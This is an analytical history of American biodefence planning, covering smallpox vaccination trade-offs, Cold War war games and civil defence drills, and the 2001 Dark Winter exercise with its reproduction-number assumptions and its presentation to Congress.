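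This calculation overstates the benefit of vaccinating in advance, because health workers can also vaccinate people after an attack has begun, and the vaccine often still protects those who get it within a few days of exposure. Suppose that a quick response would save four fifths of the victims. Vaccinating in advance would then save only 200,000 extra lives in the larger attack and 2,000 in the smaller one. The break-even probabilities would rise to about 1 in 415 and 1 in 4, and the experts' range would no longer be enough to decide whether to vaccinate in advance against the larger attack.

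The relevant probability is the chance of an attack while the vaccine still protects people. If protection lasted ten years, a 4.8 percent chance over that time would be about 0.5 percent a year. The result also depends on the death toll, which depends on how fast smallpox spreads, and experts disagree about that.

Counting every death equally is also a moral choice. Someone killed by the vaccine would probably have lived without it, and would have died because of a campaign the government organised. If officials gave such a death twice the weight of a smallpox death, the smaller attack would need a probability of about 1 in 10 to justify vaccination. Waldron criticises Sunstein for paying too little attention to who bears the burdens of preventing a catastrophe, and adding up lives does tend to hide who bears them.

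Bozzette and colleagues made a similar calculation for a range of hypothetical attacks. Assuming that officials would isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts, they estimated 7 deaths in the mildest scenario and 54,728 in the most severe. They recommended vaccinating the general public beforehand only if a national attack, or several attacks, seemed highly likely.

They were much more favourable to vaccinating health workers, which they expected to cause 25 deaths. Hospital staff would be among the people most exposed in an outbreak, so each vaccination would do more good. They estimated that vaccinating health workers would save lives on balance if the chance of the most severe attack was above 0.2 percent, or the chance of an attack on a single building was above 22 percent. They favoured it unless the chance of any attack was very low. The US government began vaccinating health workers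 the same year.

### When the worst case is a safer guide

Sunstein (2019), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but lists four conditions under which it is attractive. In two of them, minimizing expected loss would lead to the same choice, because the worst outcome is either very bad and reasonably likely, or very unlikely but so bad that the expected loss is still large. The smallpox attack with a million deaths could be an example of the latter. In the third, very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, as might happen with an epidemic that either dies out quickly or gets out of control. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities can't be assigned to the outcomes. In the last two cases, Sunstein remains cautious if avoiding the worst would be very expensive or would mean giving up large benefits.

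Officials can often judge those costs without knowing how likely the catastrophe is. In his 2024 article, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Storing smallpox vaccine costs money, but it doesn't expose anyone to the vaccine's side effects, which can be fatal. The government can wait for an actual case before vaccinating the public. Someone who thinks an attack very unlikely could therefore support a stockpile but oppose mass vaccination, even after seeing the same frightening scenario as everyone else.

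The argument for cheap precautions has a limit because there are so many possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and as many lesser hazards of known probability. If it spends heavily to eliminate even one of the catastrophic hazards, it may have nothing left to spend on an extremely bad one with a 90 percent chance of happening. Stockpiling a separate vaccine for every imaginable attack would have the same problem, which is another argument for all-hazards purchases such as isolation wards.

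## How did Cold War civil defence become biodefence?

In the 1950s, American strategists rehearsed nuclear war through written scenarios, role-playing games and national drills because they had no records of a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Biodefence planners later adopted all three methods to rehearse germ attacks.

### Scenarios and games at RAND

Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked at RAND in the 1950s, did more than anyone to make the scenario a standard tool for thinking about nuclear war. His scenarios drew attention to causes and moments of decision. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, calls this method a "non-calculative technique". Kahn could ask what a president would do after losing one city without knowing how likely such a loss was.

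Kahn's best-known scenario is an "escalation ladder" of 44 rungs that ends in all-out nuclear war. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) objects that such writing assumed leaders would stay rational after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Many people also thought it indecent to plan for such a war. Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, compared them to the Victorians, whose silence about forced prostitution had let it continue in England for years after it had largely ended on the Continent. The risk that silence will let a harm continue is a good reason to discuss a catastrophe, but it doesn't make any particular scenario accurate.

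In a written scenario, the author decides what both sides do. RAND's staff also designed games in which players made those decisions, and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) uses RAND's archives to compare two of these games. The mathematicians' game, from 1954, covered nineteen countries and had fixed rules. A table gave the percentages of capital, population and military forces lost in a hydrogen bomb attack. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their first moves, and the player in charge of the Middle East then occupied both.

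RAND's social scientists thought this was ridiculous and played their own game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists formed American, Soviet and West European teams, and three senior diplomats joined them for a month in the last round. The teams sent their moves secretly to referees, who could leak part of a move to the other side or pass on false information. A "Committee on Nature" introduced events that no government controlled, such as a famine or the death of a leader. No round ended in nuclear war. One of the social scientists recalled that players felt a "crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

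*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes this restraint to the realism of the second game, which made players feel how serious their actions were. That may be right, but the games also had different players, rules and purposes. Nobody can check what the mathematicians were thinking, because RAND no longer had a machine that could play the recordings.

Later games provide better evidence. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at MIT, adopted the social scientists' format, though he admitted in *Political Gaming* (1959) that people still raised their eyebrows at grown men playing such games. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of 26 games between 1958 and 1972, and were reluctant to use them even when the opponent had none. Reid Pauly, who studied the records, found that players seldom made moral arguments and worried more about retaliation, practicality and their country's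 reputation. For these players, at least, rehearsing a nuclear crisis did not create a desire for nuclear war.

### Operation Alert

RAND's games involved a few dozen specialists at most. The Federal Civil Defense Administration wanted the whole country to rehearse, and in June 1954 it held its first annual Operation Alert drill. Sirens sounded in 54 cities, and bank clerks and factory workers went into basements and subway tunnels, according to WUWM's *The Chilling Reality Of Cold War Nuclear Survival* (2014).

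The 1955 drill was much larger. *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (Oakes, 1993) describes how planners listed 92 target cities, told 50 of them in advance that they would be bombed, and kept seven more for surprise attacks. They estimated 8.2 million dead and 24 million homeless. President Eisenhower, his cabinet and some 15,000 federal employees left Washington for 31 secret sites. The White House ran the only press centre, in Richmond, Virginia, well away from those sites. Television executives suggested that Eisenhower broadcast live early in the drill to show that he was alive and the government was working.

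The 1956 drill lasted a week and imagined 97 hydrogen bombs falling on 52 cities. George Meany, the head of the country's main trade union federation, took part by sending Eisenhower a telegram that began "In this dark hour of our nation's history" and promised that his members would not strike. Staff at Mercy Hospital in Canton, Ohio, evacuated the building in 45 minutes, with Boy Scouts and Girl Scouts among the volunteers playing patients.

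By Oakes's account, the planners had decided beforehand that the drills would show Americans coping. But at a cabinet meeting on 17 June 1955, the last day of that year's drill, Eisenhower said that the ordinary processes of running the country "will simply not work" after such an attack, and that the survivors would have to live under strict control, as if in one big camp. He also thought that a similar test might give the Soviet general staff pause. The following January he noted in his diary that the damage in a hypothetical war depended much more on how many bombs the Soviets had than on anything American civil defence did. The drills continued for another five years with the same reassuring message.

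Operation Alert is an early example of an exercise that changed beliefs. It seems to have made the men in charge more pessimistic, although they were using it to build public confidence.

### What the historians disagree about

Guy Oakes thinks the purpose of civil defence was to build public confidence. Deterrence required Americans to accept the risk of nuclear war, and they were unlikely to accept it if they expected to die in one. The publisher's summary of *The Imaginary War* (Oakes 1995) describes civil defence as a system of "emotional management" meant to control fear and give people the resolve to live with the Cold War. Officials wanted people worried enough to train but not so worried that they panicked. *Would You Pass the Panic-Proof Test?*, in Smithsonian magazine, describes a 1953 magazine article by Val Peterson, the head of civil defence, called "Panic: The Ultimate Weapon?"

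The cabinet minutes are good evidence of what Eisenhower believed, but they can't show whether the drills changed how ordinary people felt. Some people clearly resisted. Pacifists in New York refused to take shelter each year. A group of young mothers brought hundreds of protesters to City Hall Park in 1960 and 2,500 in 1961, the year of the last Operation Alert, according to PBS.

Tracy Davis, a theatre historian, interprets the same drills as theatre in her book *Stages of Emergency* (2007). Its cover text, quoted in a Library of Congress catalogue record, describes Western nations "rehearsing nuclear war" through staged drills and evacuations. Oakes also calls Operation Alert a drama, but he means a show with a fixed happy ending. Actors rehearse to get better, so seeing the drills as rehearsals makes them look less like a fraud. The staff in Canton probably did learn how to empty a hospital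 quickly, which would have been useful in a fire even if it offered little protection against a hydrogen bomb.

In *The Future of Fallout, and Other Episodes in Radioactive World-Making*, the anthropologist Joseph Masco writes that the United States has been permanently mobilised for war since 1941, and that this depends on "national security affects", the shared feelings about danger that make people support security policies. He argues that the war on terror inherited these feelings from the Cold War. Oakes describes officials trying to make nuclear war seem bearable, while Masco puts more weight on how the government kept the danger vivid.

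Masco's thesis is hard to test, because not all of people's reasons to be afraid come from their government. He discusses the false missile alert that reached phones across Hawaii in January 2018. It brought to mind decades of nuclear drills, but North Korea had also tested intercontinental missiles the year before.

Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff pay much less attention to feelings. They study the technical offices behind the drills, where experts worked out which parts of the economy the country could not do without. Interviewed in *'Historically inclined' anthropologists trace the evolution of US emergency risk assessment* (Joy, 2022), Lakoff traces this work partly to bombing theorists between the world wars. Those theorists had looked for the points at which an enemy's industry would break down, and Cold War planners looked for the same kind of points in their own country.

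Limn's essay *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival* describes a 1956 congressional hearing at which an analyst discussed a dry dock that could withstand a blast of fifty pounds per square inch but depended on a power plant that could withstand only five. Strengthening the dock further would be useless. The analyst proposed looking for such weak links across a whole city and eventually the whole nation. By then officials had recorded the location and output of about 20,000 factories on computer tape, which they used to calculate the damage from imaginary attacks. Experts later applied this kind of analysis to natural disasters, terrorism and pandemics.

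These accounts differ partly because they rest on different records. Oakes relies mainly on White House papers and publicity material, while Collier and Lakoff searched the archives of obscure agencies. They also differ on whether the planning made sense. Oakes argues that civil defence needed working roads, water and hospitals, so it would be impossible after an attack that destroyed them and unnecessary after one that left them intact.

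This argument goes too far even for nuclear war, because an attack could destroy some cities and leave others able to help. In the 1956 drill, the small town of Wright City, Missouri, registered and fed people playing refugees from St Louis. The argument is weaker still for a flood or an epidemic, which leaves most of the country's infrastructure standing. Methods that could do little against hydrogen bombs may have been sensible once planners applied them to smaller disasters.

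### Langmuir's disease detectives

Fear of biological weapons had meanwhile led to a new institution. In 1949 the epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir joined the Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, a federal agency that had grown out of a wartime malaria programme and is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He wanted to send investigators to outbreaks anywhere in the country, but in a year of intensive recruiting he found only two doctors, both untrained.

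The prospect of germ warfare gave Langmuir an argument for more epidemiologists. In *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control*, he recalled in 1980 that the country already had too few for its ordinary needs and would need still more if biological warfare were "even a slight probability". His superiors agreed. In July 1951, 22 doctors and a sanitary engineer reported for duty as the first class of the Epidemic Intelligence Service.

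This was possibilistic reasoning, but little would be lost if the threat turned out not to be real, because the new epidemiologists could investigate natural outbreaks in the meantime. They soon had plenty to do, as reported polio cases peaked at 50,000 in 1952. The service later worked on influenza, hepatitis and hospital infections. By 1980 it had trained 1,091 officers, more than a hundred of whom had helped to eradicate smallpox.

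Germ warfare was only one reason for this success. Most early recruits applied because the Korean War had led to a draft of doctors, and they could meet their obligation by working for two years as epidemiologists. The money came from programmes for particular diseases. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, attributes the agency's growth to expanding vaccination as well as to biological warfare. Fear of germ warfare helped Langmuir get permission for the service, and polio gave it a purpose that did not depend on the threat of attack.

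Fee and Brown (2001) conclude in *Preemptive biopreparedness* that the United States had no real cause to fear a Communist biological attack at the time. If they are right, an exaggerated threat produced a lasting and useful public health service for disease surveillance. The same warnings also contributed to actual biological weapons. In *Early publications on BW theory*, a memo written around the time of the Gulf War, Langmuir says that he served on a secret military committee on biological warfare from 1947. The committee recommended a major expansion of research into both defence and attack, and he believed its report was a major basis for the decision to expand the weapons programme.

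Langmuir was less successful with the public. He helped to prepare a civil defence manual on germ warfare and co-wrote an article in 1952 pleading for "a small measure of intelligent preparedness". The article made the front page in San Francisco but, as far as he knew, had no permanent effect. He thought this was because there had been no biological equivalent of the first atomic test at Alamogordo, and that a single proven attack, even a small one by terrorists, would change people's minds "in a hurry".

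### From nuclear crises to an outbreak in Denver

As the Cold War ended, American governments stopped using the term "civil defence" and merged its organisations into emergency management agencies, according to the research organisation CNA (2026). By then Robert Kupperman had helped apply civil defence methods to terrorism. He had worked at the White House's Office of Emergency Preparedness, the later name of an agency that modelled the effects of nuclear attack on the economy. In the 1980s he ran crisis simulations at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to Cultural Anthropology's study questions on Lakoff's 2008 article, Kupperman helped lay the foundations of preparedness and identified problems that different crises have in common. All-hazards planning is based on the same idea that different crises share problems.

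President Clinton became interested in germ attacks partly through fiction. Liptak, in *Pathogen induced collapse*, quotes an account that Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about a biological attack on New York, and began asking friends and cabinet members about it. After a White House meeting on another subject, he took aside John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, and asked whether the plot was plausible. In May 1998 Clinton announced that the government would stockpile medicines and vaccines against biological attack.

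Clinton had other sources of information besides the novel. Secret Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes had come to light in the 1990s, and in 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult had attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. Preston had consulted more than a hundred experts, including officials in Clinton's own administration. Some of the alarm in the novel therefore came from people who worked for the president, and he could easily have mistaken it for independent confirmation.

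Donald Henderson founded the Johns Hopkins biodefence centre the same year. He had served in Langmuir's Epidemic Intelligence Service before working on smallpox eradication. The CDC opened a bioterrorism office and gave local health departments $40 million a year to prepare. Lakoff says critics thought this was far too little.

In May 2000 the federal government held TOPOFF, short for "top officials", a drill that Congress had ordered. It simulated a chemical attack in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, and an outbreak of plague in Denver. Officials and hospital staff acted out much of the response, as in Operation Alert, but this time the planners had not scripted a reassuring ending. In Denver the imaginary patients overwhelmed the hospitals, and officials tried to make urgent decisions in conference calls with dozens of people on the line. When the exercise stopped after four days, some reports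 put the deaths at 950 and others at more than 2,000.

### The missing enemy

The next year Henderson's centre and CSIS, which Hamre now ran, helped organise Dark Winter. Lakoff points out that the exercise took much of its structure from the Cold War games, including the use of controllers, but left out the team that played the enemy. RAND's political exercises and the CSIS simulations of the 1980s had both given the opponent a central part. In Dark Winter "Nature" was the only opponent, so the players no longer had to work out what an adversary wanted and how to influence him, and they concentrated on their own country's weaknesses instead.

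Lakoff compares biodefence exercises with the RAND games, but the break looks less sharp when they are compared with Operation Alert. In those drills, too, the simulated attack followed a plan written months earlier, and participants could not change the attacker's mind. Biodefence planners combined the role-playing of the games with the fixed attack of the drills. They had a practical reason, since a virus keeps spreading whatever the terrorists who released it do next.

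But leaving out the enemy also removes a check on whether the attack is plausible. A player on the Soviet team at RAND had to judge what Moscow would plausibly do, and the referees could reject an unreasonable move, including one that used weapons the Soviet Union did not have. When nobody plays the terrorists, the players don't have to explain during the exercise how the terrorists obtained the virus, why they preferred it to explosives, or whether they could attack again.

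## What happened in Dark Winter, and how was it presented to Congress?

On the evening of 22 June 2001, a group of former senior officials met as a mock National Security Council at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. They sat at a long table under stage lights while observers watched from the dark, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine. The first item on their agenda was Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border. Then Sam Nunn, a former senator playing the president, told them there was smallpox in Oklahoma City.

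John Hamre of CSIS proposed the exercise. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre designed it with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a nonprofit research institute. The Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in Oklahoma City and the McCormick Tribune Foundation, both nonprofits, funded it. Hamre later stressed to Congress that neither the government nor a contractor had paid for it.

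The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense lists 14 participants and 60 observers for Dark Winter. Some players, including James Woolsey as CIA director and William Sessions as FBI director, took roles they had once held. Frank Keating, the sitting governor of Oklahoma, played himself, and five working journalists questioned the president at a mock press conference. Lakoff says the organisers wanted people who knew how officials would react and whose conclusions current officials would believe.

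### Three meetings in two days

The script, published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, sets the first meeting on 9 December 2002, with 20 confirmed cases in Oklahoma City and 30 suspected ones in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine, about one for every 23 Americans. Keating wanted enough for all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours.

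O'Toole, playing the deputy health secretary, offered the council three ways to share out the vaccine. If officials vaccinated only patients' contacts and key workers, 8.9 million doses would remain. Vaccinating everyone in the three affected cities would leave 6.1 million, and sending doses to every state as well would leave 1.4 million. Each plan reserved 2.5 million doses for the military. The council chose to vaccinate around known cases and save the rest.

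The second meeting was held the next morning but set six days later in the scenario. There were now 2,000 cases in fifteen states and 300 deaths, and only 1.25 million vaccine doses were left. News summaries described a riot at a vaccination site in Philadelphia in which two people died. Twenty of Oklahoma's 138 hospitals had closed.

Then the controllers announced that the governor of Texas had sent the National Guard to close the border with Oklahoma to anyone without proof of vaccination. Nunn's security advisers all urged him to take federal control of the Texas Guard. The attorney general said that this question "got settled at Appomattox", where the main Confederate army surrendered in 1865. Nunn refused because he thought the guardsmen might obey their governor instead of him. He kept sending Keating out of the room to negotiate with Texas. Keating had closed Oklahoma's airports and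 roads to all but essential traffic. When asked, he said that being governor gave him the authority to do so.

The exercise ended with a meeting set on 22 December. By then there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 people had died, 200 of them from the vaccine. No doses remained, and no more would arrive for at least four weeks. A chart showed a projection of 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by 6 February, with a note that such numbers were "highly speculative". An Iraqi defector blamed Iraq for the attack, though there was no forensic evidence. Anonymous letters threatened more attacks unless American forces left Saudi Arabia and the Gulf.

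### How the design fixed the result

Lakoff writes that no possible decision could have averted disaster, and the timing of the attack explains why. People infected with smallpox have no symptoms for nine to seventeen days, and the vaccine protects them only if they get it within three or four days of exposure. The attackers released the virus on 1 December, so by the first meeting it was too late for the vaccine to protect the original victims. Those victims had caught it in shopping centres in the weeks before Christmas and had since dispersed.

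The designers also assumed that each patient would infect about ten others, a rate other experts have disputed, and that a new wave of cases would appear roughly every seventeen days. Under these assumptions, 3,000 cases became 30,000 by 3 January and 300,000 by 20 January, about when the first emergency vaccine would be ready. The players could slow the epidemic by keeping people apart, but they could not stop it before the exercise ended.

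In O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002), *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, the designers say that they worked the players' decisions into the story as far as possible, and that key decisions affected the outcome. What happened to the vaccine suggests that the players' influence was limited. On Friday night the council chose the most sparing plan, which lasted only two days in the story. On Saturday morning the briefers reported that political pressure had led to much wider distribution, with a million doses each for Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania and half a million for each of twelve more states. Nine of the 12 million doses had gone between meetings. The script leaves out the players' words, so the controllers may have been building on something the players said on Friday.

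The designers had also chosen many of the arguments in advance. Before the second meeting, Nunn received a memo listing the issues to settle, including whether to federalise the National Guard. The news from Texas that made that question urgent came later, during the meeting. Keating told Congress that there had been "no script whatsoever" after the opening remark. Nobody had written the players' lines, but the controllers were working from a 44-page script.

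A rehearsal can reasonably fix its outcome in advance, as a fire drill assumes a fire, but it is a problem when people report an assumption as a finding. At the first meeting, the players read on a slide that American health care had "no surge capacity", meaning no spare staff, drugs or supplies for a sudden rush of patients. The organisers later listed the lack of any surge capability among their published findings. This was probably true of American hospitals in 2001, but the exercise had not tested it. The findings also included a warning about civil disorder, although the riots were part of the script.

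The players' behaviour is better evidence. The controllers provoked the quarrel over the Guard, but they did not decide that the security advisers would all oppose the governor. Even John White, a former deputy defence secretary who played the defence secretary, said he felt very tentative for most of the exercise because the subject was so unfamiliar.

The designers took their rate of spread from a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* criticises them for ignoring who caught the disease. Most of the victims came from marginalised Kosovan Albanian communities, whose poor public health services made the outbreak harder to control, while the exercise concentrated on violence and how to manage it. This criticism is largely fair, although one memo in the script mentions reports that officials were isolating poor people and people of colour more often than others. The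 memo presents this as a legal problem caused by the epidemic and does not address whether poverty had helped the disease to spread.

### What the organisers wanted

O'Toole had already written a story about a smallpox attack, meant to "provoke thought and dialogue". In *Smallpox* (O'Toole, 1999), the attack happens during a vice-president's visit to an invented city called Northeast. *Smallpox* also said that only terrorists backed by a rogue state could get hold of the virus and use it. Similarly, in a memo for the second meeting in the Dark Winter script, the FBI's analysts put the chance that a domestic group had acted without a state's help at virtually zero. They were judging who would be responsible if an attack happened, not how likely an attack was.

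According to Lakoff, the designers' stated aims for the 2001 exercise were to raise awareness of the threat among senior security experts and "to catalyze actions that would improve prevention and response strategies". *Pitt Med* says more bluntly that Dark Winter was intended to shock influential people in Washington. O'Toole told the magazine that it "succeeded magnificently".

Hamre gave Congress a more neutral list of five goals. The organisers wanted to learn how an attack would affect national security, how federal and state governments would deal with each other, how leaders would ration scarce vaccine, what they would tell the public, and what ethical choices they would face. An exercise can serve both purposes, but they favour different designs. An outbreak that nobody can contain is more alarming, but one that good decisions could contain would help show how well officials handle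 it, because good and bad decisions would lead to different results.

### The hearing of 23 July 2001

A month later the organisers presented Dark Winter to a House subcommittee. Its chairman, Christopher Shays, warned the audience that some of the material was not for the squeamish. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Government Reform, he said it was better to be scared by an "improbable possibility" than to face a real catastrophe unprepared.

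That comparison is lopsided because it sets the fear of an unlikely attack against the harm of one that has already happened, which makes almost any amount of fear look worthwhile. Shays was more careful at his October hearing, where he mocked planning only for the worst case.

Hamre led the members through the exercise with charts and clips from the mock news broadcasts. Television cameras were filming the hearing, so he reminded viewers more than once that none of the events had happened. He said the organisers had expected to talk about the machinery of government and had ended up asking "how do we save democracy in America?" One of his main recommendations was to hold many more exercises.

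Shays said afterwards that he had felt as if he were in the middle of a movie and wanted to know how it turned out. When he asked his staff how the players finally got the epidemic under control, they told him that the organisers had stopped the exercise before that happened. "Kind of scary, huh?" he said. It was scary, but the organisers had chosen when to stop. In the real outbreak they used as a model, the Yugoslav authorities ended the epidemic in its fourth wave, with quarantines and 18 million vaccinations.

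That figure comes from Nunn's (2001) written testimony. He told the committee that Dark Winter was only a test but "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". He made twelve recommendations, including a larger stockpile of medicines, plans for a rush of hospital patients, research on vaccines and a review of old quarantine laws. Nunn pointed out that better disease surveillance and stronger hospitals would also help against natural outbreaks.

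To argue that the threat was real, Nunn cited the huge Soviet weapons programme, Iran's attempts to recruit that programme's former scientists, and testimony that Iraq had possessed 300 biological bombs in 1991. None of this evidence came from the exercise. He also said it was "important not to overstate this threat", and wanted the government to weigh biological, chemical, nuclear and missile threats against each other, which he did not think anyone had done.

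Shays had already reached his own conclusion. When his colleague John Tierney asked him which was more likely, a stray missile from North Korea or a terrorist attack like the one in the exercise, Shays said that if he had money to guard against only one, he would spend it on the terrorist attack. Comparing two threats is better than considering one alone, but he did not estimate how likely either was.

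### The Vice President and the Senate

Hamre told the hearing that he was meeting Vice President Cheney's chief of staff the next day. According to *Pitt Med*, Cheney watched the tapes after September 11 and asked for a briefing, which O'Toole and others gave him that month. The government ordered new smallpox vaccine within the week. The exercise may have influenced the order, but Cheney had just seen terrorists kill nearly 3,000 people, and the government had contracted for 40 million doses before Dark Winter.

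The organisers presented the exercise to a Senate subcommittee on 25 October. The Senate Committee on Armed Services' *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism* (2002) records that the senators had planned the hearing before September 11. Before it took place, someone posted anthrax to the Senate, and the staff had to organise the hearing without their usual rooms and phones.

Mary Landrieu, who chaired the hearing, said Dark Winter appeared to have foreshadowed the attack. The resemblance was loose, since anthrax does not spread from person to person and the attacker had used envelopes. John Warner praised the organisers and compared their work to Paul Revere's ride, but added that "we cannot scare America".

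The senators also had to consider whether to vaccinate everybody before any attack, a question the exercise was not designed to answer. Carl Levin, trying to estimate the deaths aloud, said that a vaccine that killed one person in 1,000 would kill 100 in every million. The correct figure is 1,000. His assumed death rate was also hundreds of times higher than the rate implied by Bozzette and colleagues' later estimate of 482 deaths.

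### Were these exercises perception management?

In *Prudence or Panic?*, Erickson and Barratt (2004) examined Dark Winter and the first two TOPOFF drills. They studied the media coverage and the language that planners and participants used, and compared the exercises with the civil defence drills of the Second World War and the Cold War. They argue that the exercises tested for weaknesses but were also "perception management", designed to reassure the public that the government could cope and to deter enemies.

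Erickson and Barratt's argument fits Operation Alert much better than Dark Winter, because Operation Alert's planners had decided beforehand to show Americans coping. Dark Winter's organisers also wanted to change perceptions, but their exercise was not reassuring. It ended with a million projected deaths, and its players then told Congress in public that the country was not ready. The hearing was also unlikely to deter an enemy, who would have learned from it that the United States had enough smallpox vaccine for about 4 percent of its people.

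News coverage also can't show what readers came to believe, or why. *Pitt Med* says that few people heard about Dark Winter at first, and that most of those who did were not very alarmed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) attributes the later alarm to the anthrax letters. In its account, daily reports of new cases in autumn 2001 left Americans more fearful than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis, and bioterrorism, once discussed only in narrow policy circles, was constantly in the news. Journalists had good reason to write about Dark Winter by then, but most of the fear probably came from the real attacks.

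### Does a detailed story seem more likely?

A well-known experiment suggests that a scenario could raise people's estimates of a threat. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion followed by the break.

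This is a mistake, because every future that contains both events also contains the break in relations, so the two together can't be more likely than the break alone. Psychologists call it the conjunction effect or conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the break a cause, which made the break easier to imagine, but adding an invasion could only lower the odds.

Dark Winter had many details of this kind, including a crisis in the Gulf, former Soviet scientists working in Iraq and Christmas shoppers in three states. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a smallpox attack in a given year were 1 in 1,000 and that one in ten such attacks would come during a crisis with Iraq. The chance of an attack and a crisis happening together that year would then be 1 in 10,000, yet many people would find that scenario more convincing than a smallpox attack alone.

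Tversky and Kahneman's experiment shows how Dark Winter could have misled its players about the odds of an attack, but it doesn't establish that this happened. The analysts in the experiment were making forecasts, whereas the players were managing a simulated attack that had already happened. O'Toole and colleagues drew their lessons from what the players said during the exercise, in later interviews and to Congress. Those statements include no estimates from before the exercise, so we can't tell from them whether any player came to think an attack was more likely.

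Some players' remarks in July suggest that they could be alarmed by the exercise and still think an attack unlikely. Margaret Hamburg, who had played the health secretary, told the House hearing that smallpox "remains a low-probability threat, but a very high consequence". Nunn said that drug companies could not be expected to make millions of doses for free when the likelihood of needing them was "certainly not very great". Both had worked on the threat from these weapons for years, so they may have been harder to sway than someone new to the subject.

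Some of the politicians who heard the testimony were also already familiar with the subject. Before Hamre played the first video, Benjamin Gilman, a member of the House subcommittee, said that the debate about bioterrorism had moved from "if" to the seeming inevitability of "when". He cited the bombings in New York and Oklahoma City as the reason.

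## Was Dark Winter right about how fast smallpox spreads?

Dark Winter's final chart showed 3 million cases mostly because the exercise assumed that each person with smallpox would infect ten others, a reproduction number (R) of 10. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and eventually ends when R is below 1.

*Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* (Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner, 2008) defines the basic reproduction number, R0, as the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune and nobody tries to stop the disease. The effective R is the average in a real place, where some people are immune and doctors isolate the sick. If R0 is 5 and a fifth of the population is immune, the average patient infects four people. Both numbers depend on how people live as well as on the virus, so smallpox can have a much higher R in a crowded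 hospital ward than in a village.

### How differences in R compound

Duffy (2003), who described the exercise in the hobby magazine Backwoods Home, wrote that the designers assumed the attackers infected 3,000 people in three shopping malls. The chart in the script also starts from 3,000. Multiplying each wave by R gives the size of the next. The table does this for four values of R and leaves out vaccination, isolation and every other control measure.

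| R | First wave | Second wave | Third wave | Fourth wave | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,333,000 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 | 468,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 | 120,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 45,000 |

The four waves in the top row match the exercise's chart, although the chart labels the fourth wave as the total. An R of 10 is five times an R of 2, but it makes the fourth wave 125 times as large because the fivefold difference is multiplied three times. If a third of the patients died, as in the chart, about 1.1 million people would die at an R of 10, 40,000 at 3 and 15,000 at 2. Even 15,000 deaths would be a catastrophe, with five times as many people killed as on September 11.

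The designers' chart seems to leave out control measures too, since its numbers grow tenfold at every step. Yet by the last meeting the country had used up its vaccine and closed its schools, and shoppers were staying away from malls. Duffy says the players had asked for a worst case, but the speaker's notes for the chart, in the script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, begin "We project". A player could easily have taken the worst case for a forecast, despite the warning that the numbers were speculative.

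The choice of R also affects which responses look worthwhile. An outbreak shrinks without other measures once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R0, because the average patient then infects fewer than one person. That threshold is 90 percent if R0 is 10, two thirds if it is 3, and half if it is 2. The country had far too little vaccine to reach any of these levels. But health workers can stop smallpox while vaccinating far fewer people if they find each outbreak and vaccinate those around it, which is partly how they eliminated the disease from West Africa.

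How well isolation works also depends heavily on R. An analysis reported by Nishiura and colleagues found that smallpox patients cause only 23.8 percent of infections before their rash appears. If doctors could isolate every patient by then, an R of 3 would fall to about 0.7 and the outbreak would die out. An R of 6 would fall to 1.4, close enough to 1 for contact tracing to end the outbreak. An R of 10 would fall only to 2.4, so the epidemic would keep growing quickly even with perfect isolation, which no health service could achieve.

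### How the designers arrived at ten

Lakoff says the designers used the rate from Yugoslavia because it would produce a cascading crisis. Duffy describes a more methodical choice. He says the designers began with 34 occasions when someone brought smallpox into a country that no longer had it. Of these, 24 were in winter, when smallpox spreads most readily and when the imagined attack took place. The designers then picked the six outbreaks that most resembled their scenario. Each had 10 to 19 second-generation cases, and the designers chose 10 as a conservative figure.

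Duffy mentions Yugoslavia only as a sign that 10 was a cautious figure. A pilgrim caught smallpox in Iraq and infected 11 people after returning home. Doctors missed all 12 cases and recognised the epidemic only after another 140 people had fallen ill.

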